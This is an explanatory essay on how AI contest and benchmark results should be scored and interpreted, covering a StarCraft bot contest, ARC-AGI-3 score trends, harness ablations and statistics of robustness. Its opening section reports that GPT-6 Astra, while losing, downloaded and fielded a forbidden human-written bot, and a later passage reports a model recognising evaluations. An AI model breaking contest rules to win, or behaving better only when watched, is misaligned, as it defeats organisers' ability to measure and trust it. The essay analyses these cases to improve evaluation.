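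GPT-6 Astra broke the rules in a version called Hillclimb, where it and Claude Opus 5.5 had to beat progressively stronger opponents. Bauer reports in *GPT-6 Astra schummelt bei StarCraft-Experiment und kopiert einfach einen bestehenden Bot* that the models could practise against established programs but were expressly forbidden to read the source code. Kicevski (2026) dates the match to 2 October in *GPT-6 Astra Tried to Replace Its StarCraft Bot With a Human-Written Rival*. Astra was losing to human-written opponents when it downloaded Stardust, a program Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen wrote in 2020, and used it in place of its own.

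Stardust was the strongest program it could have picked, but winning with Stardust would have measured Nielsen's programming. McPheeters uses Stardust as the 100-point reference for his scale, and no language model has scored higher.

McPheeters confirmed the incident on X. Clubic reports that he restored Astra's code to an earlier version so that the copied program would not contaminate it, then let the model continue. A few hours later, he said Astra's own program was beating some of the leading ones.

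Restoring the code doesn't necessarily return the model to its earlier state. If Astra had read parts of Stardust and they were still in its context, it could have reused the ideas in its own program. To rule this out, an organiser would have to restore the code, context and notes from before the download.

McPheeters and Rod Breslau, an esports journalist who was following the match, both wrote that Astra had become frustrated. *Модель GPT-6 Astra скачала чужого бота во время турнира StarCraft* (2026), a report on the technology site iXBT, cautions that these accounts describe a sequence of events and do not prove that the model had emotions or meant to break the rules. An organiser doesn't need to settle that question, because the download broke the rule whatever caused it, and the score no longer measured what it was supposed to.

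Human competitors have caused similar trouble. Stardust's licence forbids anyone to enter a modified version in a StarCraft AI contest without Nielsen's written consent. Nielsen's reason, as quoted by Bauer, was that tournaments in 2018 had received many barely changed copies of his previous program, Locutus.

Some contests allow agents to copy a rival's program, as some did in CATArena. Copying the leader is a sensible response to the results, but the higher win rate that follows is weak evidence that the agent can improve a program itself. To measure that ability, organisers can check the programs for shared code, or keep them private and show agents only the match logs.

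Blocking the download would have been better than reversing it. Clubic points out that Astra must have had network access. The Kaggle contest turns off the internet during evaluation, which prevents this breach, but an entrant may still find other ways around the rules on the machine it runs on.

### Void, zero or counted

Organisers need to decide before the contest how to treat a run in which an entrant breaks the rules, because the choice can change who wins. They can count the result as it stands, score it as zero, or void it and leave it out of the average.

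Suppose entrant C plays ten matches. It follows the rules in seven, winning four and losing three, and wins the other three with a copied program. Entrant D follows the rules in all ten of its matches against the same opponents and wins five.

| Treatment of the three matches | C's win rate | D's win rate | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted | 7 ÷ 10 = 70% | 50% | C |
| Void | 4 ÷ 7 = 57% | 50% | C |
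| Zero | 4 ÷ 10 = 40% | 50% | D |

An organiser who waited until after the contest to decide would in effect be choosing the winner. Even an impartial organiser would struggle to show that the result had not influenced the decision.

Each treatment also measures something different. Counting the matches shows what the entrant can achieve when nobody enforces the rule, which may interest someone studying security but is little evidence of its skill at programming. Scoring them as zero shows how often it wins legitimately. This is the natural choice for a prize, because an entrant then gains nothing by breaking the rules, but it can understate the entrant's ability if it could have won some of those matches honestly.

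Voiding the matches is fair only if the entrant is as likely to break the rules when winning as when losing. An entrant gains more from voiding if it cheats more reliably in matches it would have lost. Astra downloaded Stardust after a series of losses. If C likewise copied only when it was about to lose, it would have won four of ten matches honestly, and voiding the three in which it copied raises its win rate from 40% to 57%.

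McPheeters used a fourth option, which was to roll Astra back and let it continue. This gives the best view of what the model can do by itself, as long as the rollback is complete, but it also gives the model another attempt. If organisers allow unlimited restarts, an entrant that breaks the rules loses only time, so they should fix the number of restarts in advance and count the lost time against the entrant.

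The rules also have to define a breach precisely enough for someone else to apply them. "No cheating" would leave it unclear whether a model may read a strategy guide, reuse a standard piece of code or study a rival's replays. StarSkirmish clearly banned reading source code, which made the decision easier.

However organisers treat rule breaches, they should publish the number of breaches next to the score. Readers can then calculate the results under the other treatments and see when two entrants with the same win rate behaved very differently.

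### Evidence from the play itself

A log can show how an entrant reached its score. If the entrant adapted, the log should contain a point where something unexpected happened and the entrant changed its play as a result. A program that is searching keeps trying actions whether or not it has a hypothesis about what they do. A program that was prepared in advance may act correctly before it has seen any evidence.

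Schema is a harness in which a model writes a game's rules as a program, and its logs make adaptation unusually easy to check. Before each move, the harness uses the program to predict the result. If the prediction is wrong, it cancels the rest of the plan and shows the model what happened. On level three of ls20, the program predicted that a key would stay orange, but it turned blue. The program then matched 138 of the 139 moves so far. After the model added a rule for the object that changes the key's colour, the program matched all 139. An entrant that already knew the game would have had no reason to make this mistake.

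Such a log still doesn't prove that the written rules caused the good play, since a model could write sensible notes and then ignore them. An ablation, in which researchers remove one part of a system and run it again, tests this more directly. *Schema* reports ablations with Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten public games that take people the most moves:

| Version of the harness | Score on the ten games |
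|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| Without checking the program against past moves | 62.3% |
| Without tools for planning inside the program | 59.2% |
| With rules in ordinary prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| Without checking predictions during play | 52.4% |

Every removal lowered the score by at least ten points. The four reduced versions scored so closely that their order may be due to chance. The largest drop came from removing the check that flags when the game has just contradicted the model. On level two of ls20, the model without this check treated refuelling stations as reusable. It continued for 42 moves after the first sign that this was wrong, went back to an empty station and ran out of energy.

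Changing the rules after a surprise can also make them worse. In the game ar25, a model that couldn't check its program against past moves revised the program to fit the current level better. The revised program matched only 65.2% of the recorded moves, down from 97.7%. In a log of the current level alone, this would have looked like successful adaptation.

The ablations also show how much people contributed. The model found the rules of each game, but the researchers designed the procedure for writing them down, testing them and planning with them. With Claude Fable 5, an ordinary coding harness scored 58.7% on the public games and Schema scored 99.2%, so the 40-point difference comes from the harness. Schema's procedure is at least general, because it also improved results on DiG-bench and on MazeBench, a puzzle world with 256 rooms.

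MazeBench provides the best example of a rule that carried over. After about 2,600 moves, GPT-6 Astra, running in Schema, learned that a player on ice keeps sliding until something blocks the way or the ice ends. Roughly 25,000 moves later, after the harness had compacted its context at least 20 times, the model reached a different ice maze. It added the new layout to its program, found a 38-move route and followed it with no wrong predictions. Neither memorising the first maze nor trying random moves would have produced that route.

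Astra also writes explicit rules without Schema. ARC Prize found that Astra's notes on ARC-AGI-3 resembled code. One note linked each operation to the screen coordinates of its button, and another listed the order in which to lengthen and shorten parts of a mechanism. When ARC Prize ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets a model run its own code, Astra built tools for each game. For tu93, a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes. It then added programs for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols, and a script that compared its predictions with what it saw. The tools matched the game's difficulties, as one would expect if Astra was learning the game. But PRO-LONG gave Astra a code interpreter that the human testers didn't have, so ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

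Under the Standard harness, Astra's visible notes were the only reasoning it could carry from one move to the next, so they probably guided its play. An organiser could test this by changing a note to give the wrong position for a button. If Astra clicks the wrong position, it is relying on the note. If it clicks the button, it has worked out the position again from the screen.

This kind of evidence is scarcest for Astra's best result, 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, because ARC Prize can't read the reasoning that this harness preserves. ARC Prize is left mainly with the moves, which it could compare with its estimates of how many moves each level needs from someone who already knows the game. An unprepared player should need extra moves when a new mechanic appears and fewer once it understands the mechanic. If Astra had played close to the minimum from the first move of each new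 game, that would be a reason to suspect preparation.

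## What a result says about robustness outside the contest

A log can show that an entrant adapted to the games it played. A company deciding whether to use the same system wants to know how it will cope with situations that nobody has tested. Getting from one to the other takes three inferences:

1. from the games played to all the games in the pool
2. from the pool to other unfamiliar tasks
3. from unfamiliar tasks in a test to deployment, meaning real use

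Each can fail even if the ones before it hold.

### From the games played to the whole pool

Suppose that an entrant finishes all 55 of an organiser's held-out games. It might still fail some other games from the same pool, because it may have been lucky in the games it got. If its true failure rate is p, its chance of finishing n games in a row is:

P(no failures) = (1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

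Upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ n)

For 55 games the bound is 5.3%, and the shortcut 3 ÷ n gives almost the same answer. An entrant with a higher failure rate would get through all 55 games less than one time in twenty. The bound shrinks slowly as the organiser adds games:

| Games played without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 11 | 24% |
| 55 | 5.3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

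A single failure in 55 games would raise the bound to 8.3%.

GPT-6 Astra's best run on ARC-AGI-3, which scored 99.9%, is a real example. Astra almost certainly finished all 55 semi-private games in that run, because missing only the last level of a nine-level game would have lowered the score by 0.36 points. But the bound assumes a run chosen in advance, and this was the best of six runs with the harness that preserved Astra's reasoning. The other five scored between 96.7% and 98.6%, so Astra may have left a few games unfinished in those runs.

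The calculation also assumes that the organiser drew the games at random from the pool. If ARC Prize divided its private games at random between the semi-private and fully private sets, a failure rate of 5.3% would mean about three failures among the 55 fully private games. The bound doesn't cover harder games or games from different designers.

Finally, the bound holds only if the games are independent tests. If the 55 games came in 11 families of five, and an entrant that could finish one game in a family could always finish the rest, it would have passed only 11 separate tests, and the bound would be 24%. ARC Prize's check for near copies makes such an extreme case unlikely, but all the games follow the same design rules, so they may not be fully independent.

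### From the pool to other unfamiliar tasks

Testing an entrant on more games from the same pool can't show whether it would do well on other kinds of tasks. ARC-AGI-3 is a good example because its scores rose so quickly in 2026 that people have proposed several explanations.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 in March, 0.50%, according to figures ARC Prize revised in April. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* had originally reported 0.25% for that model and a best score of 0.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives lower scores for the next models, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. Scores began to rise with Claude Opus 4.8, which reached 1.5% according to Alberto's newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

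| 2026 | Model | Score on the semi-private games |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Before July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Early July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Late July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

All six scores come from ARC Prize's provider-neutral setup, so Astra's 99.9% doesn't belong in the table. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) still reported both Astra scores on 28 October.

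The formula exaggerates some of these jumps because it squares the ratio of moves. An entrant that completed the same levels in half as many moves would quadruple its score, roughly the increase from GPT-5.6 Sol to Opus 5. But Opus 5 also got further. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, it solved five previously unsolved games, four of them at or above human level.

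ARC Prize takes the scores to measure the remaining gap between AI and people. *ARC-AGI-3* calls this gap a moving target by definition, which is why the foundation keeps building new versions of the benchmark. ARC Prize considers Astra's results meaningful progress towards generalisation, but not proof of artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, goes further in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, where he says that people may one day date the creation of AGI to about now, and perhaps to this model.

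ARC Prize's reading is easier to defend because this kind of test is better at revealing weaknesses than at ruling them out. A model that fails at games untrained people can finish lacks something those people have, but success doesn't rule out other weaknesses. *ARC-AGI-3* gave a reason to expect them when it argued in the spring that reasoning models work well only in fields where they have enough knowledge and can get exact feedback on their answers. If that is still true, a model could master puzzle games and remain weak in a field where nobody has collected the data.

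### Three explanations for the rise

One explanation is that the models became better at adapting. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize attributes Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning, which helped it explore and plan with less guidance. Opus 5 translated tasks into algebra and worked out equations for reflections, which ARC Prize's researchers had not seen a model do before. Another example, from OpenAI, is GPT-5.6 Sol beating a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. This single publicised win shows that the model can beat such a challenge, but not how often it does.

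Another explanation for the rise is better handling of memory. OpenAI's two memory settings almost tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games, so some of the low scores earlier in the year probably understated what models could learn. But the settings can't explain the whole rise, because Sol scored only 38.3% with them on the easier public games, while Astra, with similar help, scored at least 96.7% on the harder semi-private ones.

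The remaining explanation is training on similar games. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3 and its format had become public, and the company hasn't explained the jump in score. The Decoder describes how such training could work without access to the private games. People would label useful moves, failed attempts and recoveries in similar puzzles, and reinforcement learning would reward the model for exploring, discovering rules and correcting itself. This description is plausible, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic trained Opus 5 this way.

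Specialised training can produce high scores on tests in this series. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that the company's researchers trained from scratch on ARC data. Training it and generating its answers took just over four hours on one graphics processor. The model solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, about the same as some much larger general models. It solved about 17% on ARC-AGI-2, which uses the same kind of grids but needs more steps of reasoning. A model that can only fill in grids can therefore get the same ARC-AGI-1 score as one that can also write a letter.

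These explanations are compatible. A developer could train a model on thousands of puzzle games and teach it a habit of exploring that also helps on other tasks. Finding out how widely the habit helps requires testing the model on tasks the developer didn't target.

### Do results agree across tests?

Witness, Guanghan Ning's private collection of interactive puzzle games, is the closest thing to such a check. Opus 5 scored 43.4, a statistical tie with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. It improved on Opus 4.8 by far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle built from common mechanics before making its first move, but scored below Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning said this pattern fits training on data from the same genre, although Witness can't show what data Anthropic used.

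Gregory Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that the familiar puzzle may not test novelty, and that one weak result on an unusual game could be an isolated regression. He wanted detailed results from more unfamiliar tasks. Ning later clarified that Opus 5's gains on Witness were broader but much smaller. He expects interactive puzzles to follow the path of coding tests, where models first mastered the most popular benchmark and then improved on a wider range of problems as researchers added them.

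Both are partly right. Kamradt's objection weakens the argument from the two individual games, but it doesn't explain why the overall gain was so much smaller on Witness. Differences in scoring or difficulty might explain some of that. The simplest conclusion is that Opus 5 improved at unfamiliar puzzles, but that its ARC-AGI-3 score overstates how much.

Broad collections of tests give a rougher comparison. On Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks, Astra scored 53 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 30 (*Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). On ARC-AGI-3, they scored 62.7% and 0.4%. The newer model, Astra, leads on both, but newer models lead older ones on almost any test, so this agreement is weak evidence about adaptability in particular.

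Comparing models of about the same age is more informative. Google's Gemini 4 Argon ties with Astra on the Artificial Analysis index. Hindustan Times' *Google takes aim in frontier AI race as Gemini 4 Argon leads* also reports results from the Vals Index, which covers work such as finance, coding and law and weights each sector by its share of the US economy. Argon scored 68.9%, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.0% and Astra scored 63.1%. Despite its record on ARC-AGI-3, Astra evidently isn't ahead at office work. But three models can finish in only six orders, so even perfect agreement with another test would happen by chance one time in six. Settling the matter would require many models from the same period, several unrelated contests and the same harness policy in all of them.

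Changing the tasks can also change the scores of the same models. In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index with a large share of secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks. Hospodářské noviny's *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě* reports that Chinese open models fell by tens of percent overnight, while the new mix favoured expensive American ones. Developers may have prepared their models for the old tasks, or the open models may be worse at handling ambiguity. In either case, the old scores were poor predictors of performance on the new tasks.

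### From tests to deployment

Even an entrant that handles every kind of unfamiliar puzzle may have trouble at work, because turn-based games leave out much of what makes work difficult. ARC-AGI-3 does so deliberately, to test reasoning without also testing reflexes or eyesight:

| Difficulty in real use | An example | In ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible harm | An agent deletes the only copy of a file | Players can restart a level, and the controls include an Undo action in some games |
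| Time pressure | A bank has minutes to stop a fraudulent payment | The game waits for each move |
| Sensor faults | A robot's camera gets dirty | The player receives an exact grid of coloured cells |
| Ambiguous goals | A manager asks for a "better" report | The goal is unstated but fixed, and software detects when the player reaches it |
| People who change their minds | A client halves the budget midway | The player deals with no one else |

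An efficient agent isn't necessarily safe. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that fewer moves mean less exposure to hazards, but an agent that takes only ten steps can still delete a customer's database in one of them.

Some contests include one or two of these difficulties. In live markets, for example, prices keep moving while a trader decides, and losses are permanent. But a good result there is evidence only that the entrant can cope with those difficulties in that setting, and an entrant that copes with each difficulty separately may not cope with them together.

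The chance of at least one failure also grows with the number of tasks. An entrant with a failure rate of 5.3%, the upper bound from the first inference, would fail at least once in 20 tasks about 66% of the time. That may be acceptable when a person checks every result, but not when nobody does.

A system may behave differently when nobody is testing it. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of Google's safety documents, Zvi says that Argon recognises evaluations much more often than earlier models, and that the evidence on how much this affects the results is mixed. Knowing that it is being tested doesn't enable a model to finish a puzzle, but it may lead the model to follow rules more carefully. A clean record in a contest is therefore weaker evidence about conduct than about ability. Astra's forbidden download in StarSkirmish shows that a capable system doesn't always behave well, as does OpenAI's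 decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned, which Live Science attributes to safety concerns.

### Evidence from use

Direct comparisons between contest results and deployed performance are rare, and what companies publish is hard to interpret. Google says Argon increased code submissions by agents in its coding tool, Antigravity, by more than 35% and reduced code rollbacks by nearly a third. Google also says its Chrome team used Argon to separate the browser's core page handling from a folder of about six million lines of old code, and finished months of work in weeks.

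Rollbacks are the more useful measure, because a team usually withdraws a change when it has caused trouble. But Google's figure is ambiguous. If the total number of rollbacks fell by a third while submissions rose by 35%, the share of submissions rolled back fell by about half. If the share fell by a third, the total fell by only about 10%. Google is also reporting on its own product. The figures suggest that Argon is useful to programmers, but nothing in them connects that usefulness to a score in an adaptive competition.

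EconoTimes notes that OpenAI defines AGI by economically valuable work but reported no result for Astra on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of such work. Live Science reports that outside evaluators think opaque testing makes it harder to tell how reliable the model is.

ARC Prize can point to one success in predicting what happens outside its tests. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the two earlier versions of the benchmark signalled the arrival of reasoning models and then of useful coding agents. Scores did rise as those products became practical, but this is a single sequence of events, and scores on many other benchmarks rose too. It also concerns the progress of the whole industry, so it doesn't show that the higher-scoring of two models will make fewer mistakes for a customer.

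Defenders of controlled contests rightly point out that field data seldom reveals causes. If a company's agents submit more code after a model upgrade, the model may be better, or the company may have improved the tool, given the agents easier jobs or persuaded more engineers to use them. People also correct an agent's mistakes before anyone records them. In a contest, the organiser can hold everything else constant. ARC Prize ran Astra on the same games under two harnesses and could attribute a large difference in score to how each harness handled memory. A contest can also let a system make a disastrous mistake without hurting anyone.

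The reply justifies running contests, but not treating their scores as forecasts. An organiser can show that memory limits an entrant's learning, but would need data from hospitals and banks to know how often this will matter to them.

### Average and worst-case performance

Most of the scores discussed so far are averages, while robustness depends on the bad cases. Suppose two entrants face 20 kinds of conditions:

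| Entrant | Score on 19 of the kinds | Score on the other kind | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 90 on each | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| F | 96 on each | 0 | 91.2 | 0 |

F wins on the average, which is the right result for someone whose work is spread evenly over all 20 kinds and who can tolerate an occasional total failure. F is useless to someone whose work is mostly of the one kind it fails on.

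A low failure rate is ambiguous. An entrant that fails 5% of the time might have a 5% chance of failing at any task, in which case a second attempt will usually succeed. Or it might always fail at one type of task that makes up 5% of the total, in which case trying again won't help. An organiser can tell which is true by running every game several times.

A new model can also do worse than its predecessor on some tasks while scoring higher on average. Kamradt pointed out that Opus 4.8 outperformed Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, even though Opus 4.8's overall score was a small fraction of the newer model's. A customer who upgraded because of the higher average could get worse results if their work resembled those games.

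The lowest of 100 results will usually be lower than the lowest of ten because there are more chances for something to go wrong, so organisers should compare worst-case scores only between entrants tested under the same conditions. They should also average several runs under each condition before picking the worst, or the score will mostly reflect bad luck. Even then, the score covers only the conditions the organiser thought to include, and an entrant may do worse under others.

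### What organisers could add

To support claims about other unfamiliar tasks, organisers could hold back whole kinds of condition shift, as well as individual games. If the public games always have fixed goals and accurate displays, organisers could prepare secret games in which the goal changes halfway through a level, the display sometimes shows the wrong colour, or an action takes effect three turns late. Entrants would first meet these shifts in the scored evaluation, and organisers would report the results separately for each kind.

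The arithmetic from the first inference applies here too, with kinds of shift in place of games. An entrant that copes with eight new kinds, the number of novelty categories in SAIL-ON, could still fail at up to 31% of comparable kinds. With 20 kinds, the bound falls to 14%. A hundred more games of a kind that entrants have already faced wouldn't lower it. These bounds are probably too optimistic, because they assume that the organiser picked the kinds at random from everything that might change, which nobody knows how to do.

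Reporting worst-case results would take little extra work, because organisers already have most of the data. Alongside each entrant's average score, they could publish its score on the type of condition it handled worst, its average over its worst tenth of games, and the number of mistakes it couldn't undo. The last figure is meaningful only if the games allow such mistakes, so some levels should have no restart.

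Tracking entrants in real use would be the hardest follow-up to arrange and the most informative. Before a company starts using two entrants, the organiser could publish a prediction, based on the contest, of which one will fail less often. The company would then assign jobs to them at random, so that neither is favoured with easier work, and keep the model versions and harnesses unchanged until the end. If the true failure rates were 4% and 6%, each entrant would need about 1,900 jobs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. One trial would test a single prediction about one kind of work, but an organiser that repeated it with several companies and pairs of entrants could report how often the contest's ranking had been right.
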